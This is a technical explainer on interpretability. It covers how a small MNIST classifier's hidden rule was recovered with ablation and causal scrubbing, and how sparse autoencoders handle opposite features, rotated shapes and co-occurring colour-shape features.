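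That figure measures how well the inferred rule describes the network, not how close it comes to the rule Casper used. The network mislabels 4.4% of the test images. If none of these were images where the inferred rule and the network disagree, the rule could be wrong about the true labels on as many as 8.2% of images.

Casper has since revealed the true rule. It uses the L1 distance between an image and the hint picture, the sum of the absolute differences between their pixels. Images at a small or large distance get class 1 and those at a medium distance get class 0. This looks like a different formula, but a short calculation shows that it is almost the same one. For brightness values between 0 and 1,

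|xᵢ − cᵢ| = xᵢ + cᵢ − 2xᵢcᵢ

whenever at least one of the two pixels is fully black or fully white. Adding this up over all pixels gives

L1 distance = Σcᵢ − 2m

The first term is the same for every image, so a medium distance corresponds to a medium m. The two formulas differ only at pixels where both images are grey, mostly at the edges of strokes, and by at most ½ per pixel. The rule Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found is therefore nearly equivalent to the true one.

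Ink on the stroke of the 1 counts as positive in m and ink elsewhere counts as negative, so a digit with a lot of ink off the stroke scores very low. Such a digit is "similar to the negative" in this sense, even though no MNIST digit looks like a black 1 on a white field. A large round 0 has a lot of ink off the stroke, which explains the image at the end of the left arm.

### Testing the detectors

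To check that the two groups of neurons were responsible for the classification, the researchers first set them to zero, a common kind of ablation. The result misled them because the detectors for the negative have a combined contribution to D that is below zero when they find nothing. If, to use invented numbers, that contribution were −3 without a match and +2 with one, setting the neurons to zero would add 3 to D for every image without a match. In the real network, the ablation moved almost all images into class 1, as if it had switched the detectors on.

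They therefore replaced each neuron's activation with its lowest value on any image in the dataset, which corresponds to detecting nothing. They also divided the images into those nearer the 1 and those nearer its negative. On the images nearer the negative, ablating the 31 detectors for the negative reduced agreement with the original labels to 50%, while ablating the 48 detectors for the 1 had hardly any effect. On the images nearer the 1, the effects were reversed. Ablating both groups destroyed performance on all the images. Agreement would be about 50% if every image in a half fell into class 0, since each half contains roughly equal numbers of both classes.

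The most demanding test was causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other images wherever a hypothesis implies that the replacement shouldn't matter. The researchers applied all these replacements at once:

- Each of the 121 unused neurons took its value from a random image.
- A detector that should be silent took its value from another image on which it should also be silent.
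- A detector that should be active took its value from an image with a similar m.

The network kept 93 to 94% of its original labels. This share fell below 93% only when the replacement images could differ in m by more than 1%. So replacing an image rarely changes the network's label as long as m stays about the same. The remaining 6 to 7% of labels depend on something the hypothesis leaves out.

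Casper called the solution a clear win for mechanistic interpretability and said the causal scrubbing was its most compelling evidence, but described both challenges as completely toy. The hint makes the solution a weaker test of whether a rule can be read from features alone. The visualisations showed two opposite shapes, but the exact picture c came from the hint, and the researchers chose the formula by comparing candidates with the network's labels.

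### What a sparse autoencoder should find

The following is a derivation, not an experimental result. Suppose the activations lie exactly on the two arms of the V, so that each is r + sp or r + tq with s, t ≥ 0. An SAE with one latent can only produce reconstructions b + zd with z ≥ 0, which lie on a single half-line and so cannot cover both arms. Two latents can cover them if b is at the corner r and the decoder directions are p and q. Each latent is then active on one arm, and neither is active at the corner. The dictionary would therefore contain two features for inputs that share one class label.

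The angle between the arms determines how much the second latent helps. The arms involve separate groups of neurons, 48 in one and 31 in the other. If each arm changes only its own group, p and q have no non-zero entries in common, so they are perpendicular. Suppose the arms are perpendicular, with equally many images on each, all at distance 10 from the corner, and that λ = 0.1 and b = r. Two latents then give a loss of 0.995 per image. The best single latent points along one arm and does not reconstruct the other, which gives an average loss of about 25.5. The second latent reduces the loss about fifty times as much here as in the crossbar example, so the dictionary is unlikely to merge the two arms into one latent.

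Theory supports the same prediction. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy, ignoring the limits of the encoder. Features that never occur together are stable if their directions are perpendicular, or at any angle if each is absent from at least half of the data. Dorrell also shows that a growing dictionary keeps dividing the data until each ray has its own latent. Two perfectly straight arms are two rays, so the error curve would have an elbow at two latents, like the one that Anthropic looked for but did not find in its digit classifiers. The real arms are not perfectly straight. Two latents with a fixed b can only describe a plane, and the best plane captured about 90% of the variance, so a larger dictionary would probably divide the arms further.

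Finding two latents would not prove that the network has two detectors. Suppose a layer stored m as a position on a straight line, r + (m − m₀)d, where m₀ is the central value of m. Latents in a standard SAE cannot be negative, so the SAE would need one latent along d for high values and another along −d for low ones. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, describe this as a basic limitation of standard SAEs, which split opposites such as male and female into separate latents. Their version keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent both ends of a line.

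Such opposite pairs occur in language models. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many of them among latents active on more than 10% of tokens. For each latent, they looked for the partner that maximised the product of two cosines, one between the encoder weights and one between the decoder directions. Two exactly opposite latents score (−1)·(−1) = 1, and most latents active on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. When they removed the directions of the frequently active latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, almost no frequently active latents appeared, which suggests that the activations themselves vary along these directions.

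The latents for the digit network would also be active often, on at least 28% and 23% of images if they covered everything outside the band. But perpendicular arms would give a score of about 0, so the angle between the decoder directions distinguishes the two cases. Training an SAE with signed latents also distinguishes them. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) calculate the share of squared length lost when two equally common features are put on one signed latent. If the cosine between their directions is γ, with γ at most 0, this share is (1 + γ)/2, which is zero for opposite directions and one half for perpendicular ones.

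| What the layer contains | Angle between decoder directions | Latents in a standard SAE | Latents needed if they can be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| m on one straight line | 180° | 2 | 1 |
| two detectors on separate neurons | about 90° | 2 | 2 |

Opposite directions don't necessarily have opposite meanings. In a blinded check on language models, Wieciech and colleagues rarely found a nameable contrast between the two sides of a signed latent, or between two nearly opposite latents in a standard SAE.

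Zero ablation could cause the same problem in an SAE. Setting a latent to zero leaves the activation at the decoder bias b plus what the other latents add. If b is at the corner, this has the same effect as detecting nothing. If b is closer to the average activation, the ablation leaves the activation partway along the arms and can change answers for reasons unrelated to the latent.

### One band, two detectors

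The true rule is a band on one number, yet the last hidden layer contains two detectors. There is no contradiction, because the output layer is linear. If the layer stored m on a straight line, D would rise or fall steadily as m increased and could change sign only once. It could separate high values from low ones but could not put both in the same class. Something before the output has to bend the line, and two detectors are a simple way to do this:

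D = ReLU(m − m₁) + ReLU(m₀ − m) − τ

The first term responds to high values of m and the second to low ones. With m₀ below m₁ and a small positive τ, D is negative only for middle values of m. An earlier layer may still represent m along one line. One could test this by checking whether the weights leading into the 48 neurons in the 200-neuron layer point roughly opposite to those leading into the other 31.

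Someone who saw only the two latents could easily infer the wrong rule. The strongest examples would be thin ones for one latent and, judging by the image at the end of the left arm, large zeros for the other. "Class 1 contains ones and zeros" would fit those examples, but those two digits make up only about a fifth of MNIST, while class 1 contains about half of it. A better guess would be that an image belongs to class 1 if it has enough ink on the stroke of the 1 or enough ink elsewhere. This is also wrong, as some invented amounts of ink show. In this example, the true rule assigns class 0 when ink on the stroke minus ink elsewhere is between −120 and −60, and the guess assigns class 1 when there is more than 30 on the stroke or more than 130 elsewhere.

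| Image | Ink on the stroke | Ink elsewhere | Difference | True class | Guessed class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thin 1 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| large 0 | 5 | 150 | −145 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 90 | −80 | 0 | 0 |
| heavy 8 | 40 | 140 | −100 | 0 | 1 |
| blank image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The guess is right about the clear examples but wrong about the heavy 8 and the blank image. The rule that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn inferred puts a blank image in class 1 because its m of 0 is above the band, which ends at −7762, on the same side as the 1. A latent for that side might therefore respond to any image with little ink, whatever its shape, although its strongest examples all looked like ones.

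The same rule can also produce quite different features. Consider two made-up networks with two hidden neurons each, both of which receive a number m that is never negative:

D = ReLU(m − 2) + ReLU(2 − m) − 1

D = 1 − ReLU(m) + 2·ReLU(m − 2)

Both networks give the same D for every m from 0 upwards, and both assign class 0 when m is between 1 and 3. The first has one detector for high values and one for low values. In the second, both neurons output 0 at m = 0 and increase with m. An SAE with b at that point would have no latent for the low end of class 1. The second network's features would therefore suggest a rule about high values only, even though the two networks' outputs are identical.

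A single network can also have several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks trained on Boolean functions, using networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. Several algorithms could match the same network even under causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. "One band on m" and "two groups of detectors" both describe the answers of Casper's network well. The band is enough to predict the class of a new image, but only the detectors explain why disabling 31 particular neurons disrupts the classification of images near the negative and barely affects that of images near the 1.

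## Rotated shapes: one feature for a shape, or one for each angle

Casper's digit network put two unlike kinds of image in one class by using a separate group of neurons for each. Rotated shapes vary in a more orderly way, because we know exactly how to turn one version into another. We can ask whether an upright L and an L on its side have the same activation, and if they don't, whether a quarter turn changes the activation in the same way for every image. Researchers have built SAEs that use one latent for a shape at all angles, but the training loss requires this, so the shared latent is not evidence that the network treats the angles alike. A matrix the researchers train separately is better evidence.

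### Invariance and equivariance

Write gx for the image x after a transformation g, such as a quarter turn, and ψ(x) for the activation that x produces (called h so far). A layer is invariant to g if ψ(gx) = ψ(x) for every image. It is equivariant if the activation changes predictably. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, express this as

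ψ(gx) ≈ M_g ψ(x)

where M_g is the same map for every image. Invariance is the special case in which M_g is the identity, the map that changes nothing. An invariant layer merges the angles in the network. An equivariant layer with any other M_g keeps them apart, though later weights may still merge them at the readout.

If M_g can be as complicated as we like, equivariance means little. Whenever the image can be recovered from the activation, a valid M_g is to recover it, rotate it and compute the new activation. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore looked for simple maps, mainly linear ones, and found that these describe most layers of deep image classifiers well. Even a linear M_g doesn't show that a network has learned anything about shapes. A list of raw pixels is perfectly equivariant to quarter turns, with a linear M_g that only moves each brightness value to a different place in the list.

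### Dog heads facing left and right

The best-known example of a network joining such variants comes from the image classifier Inception v1, which has to tell apart about a hundred dog breeds and has many neurons for dog heads. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied its neurons and the weights between them, without an SAE. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Both then feed neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

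A stripped-down version needs only three neurons. Let a be the evidence for a left-facing head and b the evidence for a right-facing one:

l = ReLU(a − b), r = ReLU(b − a), u = ReLU(l + r)

A left-facing head (a = 1, b = 0) gives l = 1 and r = 0. Mirroring the image swaps the two values, so the layer containing l and r is equivariant, and its M_g is the matrix that swaps two entries. The neuron u is 1 for both the original and the mirrored image, so it is invariant. If a and b are both 1, u is 0, which is consistent with Olah and colleagues' remark that the circuit behaves a little like an exclusive "or".

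Whether the network treats the two heads as the same thing thus depends on the layer. An SAE trained on l and r would need two latents, and one trained on u would need only one. Nor would the single latent for u reveal how the network got there. Olah and colleagues point out that it could have ignored the arrangement and looked for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, which would also give a neuron that responds to both directions. They could rule this out as the main mechanism because they had the weights. (The real circuit is less tidy than the three neurons above, with some connections that bypass the two pathways.)

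### An SAE with rotation built in

An ordinary SAE has trouble with an equivariant layer. The same shape has a different activation at each angle, so the SAE needs several latents for it, and nothing marks them as belonging together. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, try to avoid this by assuming that

ψ(gx) ≈ ρ(g)ψ(x)

where ρ(g) is a matrix that depends on the rotation but not on the image. If ψ(x) is a sum of features Σ zᵢdᵢ, with strengths zᵢ and directions dᵢ, it follows that

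ψ(gx) ≈ Σ zᵢ ρ(g)dᵢ

The features' strengths stay the same and only their directions change, so a dictionary needs one direction per shape, plus a matrix that turns all the directions at once.

For each image, the researchers choose one orientation as the standard or canonical one. Let x be the image in that orientation, E(h) the latents that the SAE computes for an activation h, and S(h) its reconstruction. They tried three losses:

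- Canonical loss: ‖ψ(x) − S(ψ(gx))‖². The SAE receives the activation of the rotated image and has to reconstruct that of the upright one.
- Latent loss: ‖ψ(x) − S(ψ(x))‖² + λ‖E(ψ(x)) − E(ψ(gx))‖². The SAE reconstructs upright images only, and a penalty pulls the latents of the rotated image towards those of the upright one.
- Output loss: ‖ψ(x) − S(ψ(x))‖² + λ‖S(ψ(x)) − S(ψ(gx))‖². The penalty compares the two reconstructions instead of the latents.

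All three push rotated inputs towards the same latents. Under the latent loss, the rotated images adjust only the encoder, while under the other two they also adjust the dictionary.

The matrix comes from a separate training run that does not involve the SAE. If gᵖ stands for p quarter turns, the researchers look for the matrix M that minimises

‖ψ(gᵖx) − Mᵖψ(x)‖²

on average over images and values of p. They start from M = I, the identity, which would be the right answer for an invariant layer. Mirror images require a second matrix. To reconstruct the activation of a rotated image, one runs the SAE and multiplies the result by Mᵖ. Someone has to supply p, because the training has pushed the angle out of the latents.

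*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) instead uses a group crosscoder, which computes its latents from the original image alone but reconstructs the activations of every transformed version. Gorton used 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5°, and their mirror images, so each latent has 32 decoder directions, one for each version. Erdogan and Lucic object that such a dictionary grows with the number of transformations, while theirs does not.

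The 32 directions do, however, carry information about the network. If a layer merged all the versions of a pattern, a latent for it would have 32 identical directions. In an early layer of Inception v1, the directions of curve latents matched again only after a full turn, so the layer distinguishes a curve from the same curve upside down. A line latent's directions also matched after 180°, as expected, since a straight line looks the same after half a turn. Gorton also searched for latents that are rotated copies of one another by shifting one latent's list of 32 directions to find the best match with another's. The latents formed clearer families than those of an ordinary SAE.

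### A test with planted features

Erdogan and Lucic first tested their SAEs on artificial data, with no network involved. They planted 8, 16, 18 or 32 features as directions in a space of 16 dimensions. With N features, each was present with probability 1/N, so an input contained one on average. A fixed matrix played the part of the rotation and returned every input to its starting point after four steps. (They also tried 8, 16 and 32 steps, with similar results.)

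Each feature can appear in four versions, so an ordinary SAE may have to represent up to 32 directions for 8 features, twice the number of dimensions, and up to 128 for 32 features. The equivariant SAEs were compared with five baselines. Two were ordinary TopK SAEs, a narrow one with as many latents as the equivariant SAEs and a wide one with four times as many, enough for one latent per version of each feature. Two were archetypal SAEs, also narrow and wide, whose decoder directions must be weighted averages of real activations. The fifth was a group crosscoder.

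Erdogan and Lucic scored each method on reconstruction, recovery and detection. They measured reconstruction by mean squared error, and recovery by the average cosine similarity between the planted features and their best one-to-one matches in the dictionary. For detection, they trained a probe to tell whether a feature was present from the one or four latents that differed most between inputs with and without it. The equivariant SAEs had higher reconstruction error than the other SAEs, but did better on recovery and detection as the number of features rose. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that the other SAEs learn directions that match no planted feature but help to reconstruct many different inputs.

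Some of the equivariant SAEs' lead in recovery may simply come from how recovery is scored. The score compares a dictionary with the canonical version of each feature, and the equivariant SAEs are trained with a loss that specifies that version. A narrow ordinary SAE that learned a rotated version of a feature would score lower.

The equivariant SAEs were also far from perfect. In another test, the researchers picked the canonical versions at random in each of five runs. The table gives the range of averages over the three losses. Detection is measured by an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found. A perfect detector scores 1.

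| Planted features | Recovery (cosine) | Detection from one latent | Detection from four latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.61 to 0.68 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| 32 | 0.77 to 0.81 | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.63 |

With 32 features, the best single latent was a poor detector of its feature, although the SAE's assumption about the data was exactly right.

### Four shapes in four places

The second experiment used three real networks. Two were autoencoders, one fully connected and one convolutional, which compress an image to 256 numbers and redraw it. The third was a vision transformer, a much larger network that others had trained on ordinary photographs. Each image in the experiment had one of eight simple shapes in each quadrant. The researchers rotated whole images by quarter turns, which moved the shapes to other quadrants as well as turning them. In some runs they also flipped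 the images.

No one knows the true features of these networks, so Erdogan and Lucic judged the SAEs by 180 yes-or-no questions about the images. Eight were about whether a particular shape was present, 28 about whether it was present in a particular orientation, 32 about whether it was in a particular quadrant, and 112 about whether it was in a particular orientation and quadrant. For each question they kept only the most relevant latents, rebuilt the activation from those and trained a classifier on the result. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three networks for SAEs with four active latents per input, with four latents kept and only quarter turns used.

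| Question about a shape | Best of four ordinary and archetypal SAEs | Best equivariant SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Present at all | 0.667 | 0.747 |
| In this orientation | 0.563 | 0.767 |
| In this quadrant | 0.274 | 0.405 |
| In this quadrant and orientation | 0.343 | 0.511 |

In 80 such comparisons, the best equivariant SAE lost only once, to a wide ordinary SAE on questions about quadrants.

We should read the last three rows with some caution. Before training the classifiers, the researchers used M to rotate the equivariant reconstructions back to the angle of the actual image. By their formula, this requires the true angle, so the classifier's input contains information about orientation and position that the baselines' classifiers don't get. This would explain why the equivariant SAEs scored about 0.45 on orientation with only one latent kept, while no baseline scored above 0.11. The first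 row is a fairer comparison because whether a shape is present doesn't depend on the angle, and the equivariant SAEs' lead there is smaller but still clear.

On the vision transformer, the equivariant SAEs had larger reconstruction errors than the ordinary ones but still gave better classifiers. The researchers found the same with two networks for scientific images, one for galaxies of four kinds and one for blood cells of 18 types. A likely reason is that reconstruction error measures everything in the activation, including the angle, while a galaxy's type does not depend on its angle. An SAE that uses some of its few active latents to represent the angle lowers its error but has fewer left for the type.

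This trade-off is not general. On the two autoencoders, the equivariant SAEs mostly beat the narrow baselines in reconstruction too. Among the three equivariant losses, the latent loss gave the best reconstructions and the worst classifiers on galaxies, but the best classifiers on blood cells. So we can't tell from reconstruction error which SAE has the more useful latents.

### Did the network merge the angles?

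None of these scores shows whether the networks treat a rotated shape as the same shape. Suppose a layer represents an L at its four angles by four perpendicular vectors e₀, e₁, e₂ and e₃. An ordinary SAE with enough latents would use four. An equivariant SAE could use one, with decoder direction e₀ and a matrix M that turns e₀ into e₁, e₁ into e₂ and so on. The latent would have the same value at every angle, and the reconstruction would be perfect. The SAE would use a single latent because of its training loss, even though the network represents the angles separately and its output weights might give them four different labels.

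The matrix M, by contrast, measures a property of the network. Erdogan and Lucic compared how well the learned M and the identity predict the activation of a rotated image, using R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than the average activation. If the identity predicts well, rotation hardly changes the activation. The last column below, calculated from their figures for quarter turns, gives the share of the identity's error that the learned M removes.

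| Network | R² for M = I | R² for learned M | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
| Fully connected autoencoder, shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
| Galaxy network | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| Blood cell network | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

The two autoencoders clearly do not merge the angles. Their activations change a good deal with each rotation, which we could have expected, because an autoencoder needs the angle to redraw the image correctly. The main finding is that this change is nearly linear, since a single matrix predicts nearly all of it.

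The vision transformer comes closest to merging the angles in the network, but the remaining 5% of the variance may contain the angle in a form that later layers use. Only a probe or an intervention could show whether it does. The high scores for the learned M in the last three rows are less impressive because setting M = I already gives most of each score, and for galaxies and blood cells one matrix accounts for less than half of the change that rotation causes in the activation. The assumption behind the equivariant SAE fits the two small autoencoders much better than the larger networks.

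We can predict little from these figures about a small classifier trained to name shapes at any angle, because its task doesn't require it to keep the angle. One could test whether it does by fitting M in the same way and comparing the class scores before and after a rotation. Equal scores together with a low R² for M = I would mean that the network treats the angles as the same only at the readout.

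### Shapes at every angle

Quarter turns produce only four versions of a shape. If a shape can be rotated to any angle, its activations form a closed loop. This is the simplest case of a feature manifold, a curved set of activations that together represent one property. An SAE can cover the loop with many latents, as it did for the circle in the section on handwritten digits.

The sparsity penalty encourages separate latents for different angles. Four latents can reconstruct a circle of radius 1 perfectly if they point along the positive and negative halves of two axes. At angle θ, their values add up to |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 4/π ≈ 1.27 over the circle. A latent that points straight at the activation needs a value of only 1, so every extra direction lowers the penalty for nearby angles. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves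 more generally that the standard objective is lower with extra directions of this kind than with a minimal set of axes.

Covering a loop finely can leave too few latents for everything else. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models training as the division of a fixed number of latents among features. The SAE chooses the numbers nᵢ that make

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

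as small as possible, where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on it with nᵢ latents. Suppose a circle is present in half of the inputs. Going from 8 latents to 16 reduces the average squared error on it from 0.050 to 0.013, which saves about 0.0023 per added latent over all inputs. A latent for a separate feature of length 1 that occurs once in a thousand inputs saves only 0.001. The SAE therefore does better to refine the circle and ignore the rare feature. In one simulation with a single manifold among ordinary features, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

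Real SAEs may escape this problem. When the artificial activations varied in length as well as angle, the loss stopped falling once the SAE had about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. The encoder's fixed threshold is a plausible reason. A latent that responds only within 30° of its direction when activations have length 2 needs a threshold so high that it can't respond to any activation shorter than about 1.73, so it can't cover a narrow range of angles for both strong and weak examples. A TopK encoder has no fixed threshold, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. The researchers leave open how common such variation in length is in real networks. In Inception v1 they found many latents with almost identical neighbours, which could be finely covering a manifold or could be duplicates.

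In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a few latents act as axes and together describe every point. In shattering, each latent covers its own part of the manifold, and few are active together. In dilution, the representation is spread across many overlapping latents, and no small group is sufficient. The researchers planted 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents. Capture was best with about four active latents per input, and allowing more led to dilution.

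In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, five kinds of SAE all showed dilution. For calendar years, for example, some latents responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Similarity between decoder directions was a poor guide to which latents belonged to the same manifold. Statistics on which latents were often or rarely active together worked better. So a dozen latents for an L at different angles may be pieces of one feature, and comparing their decoder directions may not reveal this.

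### Latents with several dimensions

One remedy is to give each unit of the dictionary several dimensions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group the latents into blocks of b and count active blocks instead of active latents:

ĥ = Σ D_g z_g

Here z_g is a vector of b numbers, which may be negative, and D_g holds the b decoder directions of block g. The simplest version applies TopK to whole blocks, keeping the k blocks whose z_g has the largest norm. The norm of z_g indicates how strongly a feature is present, and its direction indicates which version of the feature is present. One block of two dimensions could represent an L at every angle.

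In a test with planted manifolds, individual blocks reconstructed 93 to 97% of the variance of the manifold they matched, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The data were sums of low-dimensional manifolds, as the method assumes, so the test shows that blocks can find this structure where it exists but doesn't show that networks have it.

Larger blocks always improve the reconstruction, so Fel and colleagues chose the block size by comparing how many bits it takes to describe an activation. Grouping latents into blocks saves bits partly because it takes fewer bits to specify which ones are active. With 64 latents, specifying any four takes log₂ 635,376 ≈ 19.3 bits, while specifying one of 16 blocks of four takes 4 bits. But larger blocks also need more numbers per active block, which limits how large a block can usefully be. For DINOv3, a large vision model, blocks of two to four dimensions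 gave the shortest descriptions. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

Fel and colleagues then returned to the curve detectors of Inception v1. Individual neurons in an early layer respond to curves at particular orientations, and SAE latents divide the circle of orientations more finely. A single block covered the whole circle. As a curve turns, the block's contribution moves around several loops at once. The loops that repeat every 360°, 180° and 120° account for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. Fel and colleagues consider the many SAE latents an artifact of the method, not a property of the network.

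That view is right about the SAE latents but leaves out the network's own neurons, which also divide up the orientations. Having one block for all angles also doesn't mean that the network treats the angles alike. The variance shares allow a rough check. For a curve turned by φ, the average correlation between the block's old and new contributions is the sum of each loop's share times cos(ωφ), where ω is 1, 2 or 3. For half a turn this gives −0.59 + 0.18 − 0.12 = −0.53, or between −0.64 and −0.42 allowing for the remaining 11%, whereas an invariant block would give 1. The later weights also use the difference between angles. Olah and colleagues found that earlier detectors excite curve detectors with a similar orientation and inhibit those with the opposite one.

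## Shapes with colours: when the autoencoder joins features that occur together

The colour and shape of a red triangle occur together, unlike the angles of a rotated shape, which occur one at a time. Ideally, an SAE would describe the triangle with one latent for "red" and one for "triangle". In toy experiments, SAEs have often learned a single latent for such a combination, even though the experimenters had planted the two features separately. If red triangles and red squares each have their own latent, the two kinds of image have no latent in common, which hides their shared colour even when the network represents it identically.

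### Why one latent costs less than two

The illustration by Leask and colleagues suggested that one latent per combination is sparser than separate latents for colour and shape. Let r and t be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "red" and "triangle", and let the activation for a red triangle be h = r + t, with b = 0. Two separate latents each have the value 1, so their sizes add up to 2. A joint latent with the decoder direction (r + t)/√2, also of length 1, has the value √2 ≈ 1.41. Both descriptions reconstruct h exactly, but the joint latent lowers the penalty by 29%.

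With shrinkage included, the full loss is 2λ − λ² for the separate latents and √2·λ − ½λ² for the joint one, or 0.190 and 0.136 at λ = 0.1. The joint latent still has the lower loss at every λ below 1, the value at which the separate latents stop activating.

The saving depends on the encoder. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, pointed out that a joint latent makes the description sparser only if the separate latents stay silent when it is active. Negative encoder weights can arrange this. If a and b are the amounts of red and triangle, each either 0 or 1, the encoder can compute

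z_red = ReLU(a − b), z_triangle = ReLU(b − a), z_both = √2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

A red triangle then activates only z_both. The latent z_red still has the decoder direction r, but it now activates for inputs that are red and not triangles.

Till also warned that a joint latent can take the place of a latent for a rare feature. Suppose an SAE has latents for red and triangle and has room for one more. At λ = 0.1, a joint latent lowers the loss by about 0.054 on each red triangle, while a latent for a third feature that occurs by itself lowers it by 0.405 each time that feature occurs. The joint latent therefore lowers the total loss more if red triangles are more than about 7.6 times as common as the third feature. Till doubted that a larger dictionary would solve the problem, because the SAE might use the extra latents for combinations of the same two features in other proportions.

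*Broken Latents* (2024), a follow-up on toy models, tested the argument directly using four perpendicular features, each present independently in 20% of inputs, and an SAE with eight latents. Four latents matched the four features, one was a duplicate, two never fired, and one combined two of the features. When those two features occurred together, only the combined latent fired. They occurred together by chance in just 4% of inputs, so an SAE can learn a combined latent even when the features are uncorrelated.

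The combined latent disappeared when the encoder had to use the same weights as the decoder. The SAE then recovered the four features exactly and left its other latents unused. With shared weights, a latent for "red" can't have a negative weight on t unless its decoder direction has one too, so it stays active on red triangles, and a combined latent would only add to the penalty.

### Four features in a plane

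In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) studied a case small enough to draw. They used the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses a list of features and then recovers it. Each input contained exactly one feature from each of two sets, labelled here as colours (red or blue) and shapes (triangle or square). All four combinations were equally common, and the features' strengths were random numbers between 0 and 1.

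The network had two hidden dimensions. It stored red and blue at opposite ends of one axis, and triangle and square at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. This surprised the researchers, because each feature was present in half of the inputs and toy networks normally use superposition only for rare features. Superposition works here because red and blue never occur together, and neither do triangle and square.

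The researchers then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional activations, with five learning rates and five penalty weights between 0.01 and 1. They first gave both features in an input the same strength. At the setting they examined most closely, all five SAEs learned latents for combinations, and only one found even a single planted feature. When the two strengths were independent, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly, with decoder directions along the diagonals between a colour and a shape. A few runs with high learning rates and low penalties found planted features, but other runs at those settings reached a lower loss by learning combinations.

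Four latents along the axes reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, and so do four along the diagonals, so we can add up the latents' values to see which solution the penalty favours. For a red triangle with strengths a and b, the values of the latents along the axes add up to a + b. Those along the diagonals have the values (a + b)/√2 and |a − b|/√2, which add up to √2 times the larger of a and b. The table gives the averages, ignoring shrinkage.

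| Inputs | Sum of latents along the axes | Sum of latents along the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with equal strengths | 1.000 | 0.707 |
| Pairs with independent strengths | 1.000 | 0.943 |
| 75% single features, 25% pairs with independent strengths | 0.625 | 0.766 |

The first two rows agree with the experiment, although the diagonals' advantage falls from 29% to 6% when the strengths are independent. The penalty therefore doesn't explain why the combinations came out more cleanly in that case.

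The last row shows another of their tests, in which single features made up 75% of the SAE's inputs. More SAEs found the planted features, but many settings still produced combinations, with no clear pattern across learning rates and penalties. Anders and colleagues attribute the combinations to the penalty, but if the network stores the four features as before, the penalty favours the planted features once single features make up more than about 22% of the inputs. It is more likely that training got stuck. In a comment on the post, Till noted that many of the SAEs had not reached the lowest possible loss even with equal strengths, where every latent should have pointed exactly along a diagonal.

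Two sets of two features are also a special case because they form four combinations, the same as the number of features, so an SAE can give each combination its own latent without extra latents. Five colours and three shapes form 15 combinations from eight features, so doing the same would take seven extra latents. The researchers expected SAEs to recover the planted features as the sets grow and each combination becomes rare.

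The researchers also tried a remedy that Till had proposed, an extra penalty on the cosines between decoder directions. It didn't help, because the diagonals are at right angles to each other just as the axes are, and the penalty is therefore the same for both. When the researchers penalised the absolute values of the cosines, some latents collapsed onto the same direction and stayed there. Turning one of them away by 45° would have raised the sum of its absolute cosines with the other three from 1 to about 2.1.

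### Is a rotated dictionary wrong?

One reader objected in the comments that the SAE had not failed. It receives only activations, which contain no record of the axes the experimenter chose, and a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes. Another reader argued that the diagonals were the natural choice because they were the principal components of the data.

The argument about principal components is mistaken. In both datasets of pairs, the variance is the same in every direction, so principal component analysis favours neither the diagonals nor the axes. But the broader objection is right about the pairs with equal strengths, because every activation there lies on a diagonal and the data contain no evidence that colour and shape are separate. Evan Anders conceded that the true features of that dataset were not the ones claimed in the post.

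When the strengths of the colour and the shape are independent, the activations fill a square and contain evidence of the original axes. Positions along the square's two diagonals, however, are not independent, because a point near a corner is far out on one diagonal and close to zero on the other. A method that looked for independent coordinates could therefore find the planted features, but an SAE is trained to keep the sum of its latents small. When most inputs contain a single feature, the original axes are obvious because most activations lie on them.

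Anders also replied that a rotated dictionary would be a real problem in language models. In the toy model, "red" is half of "red triangle" plus half of "red square", because the directions for triangle and square cancel. In a language model, it is much less clear how to recover a feature for the word "the" from separate latents for "the" in several contexts.

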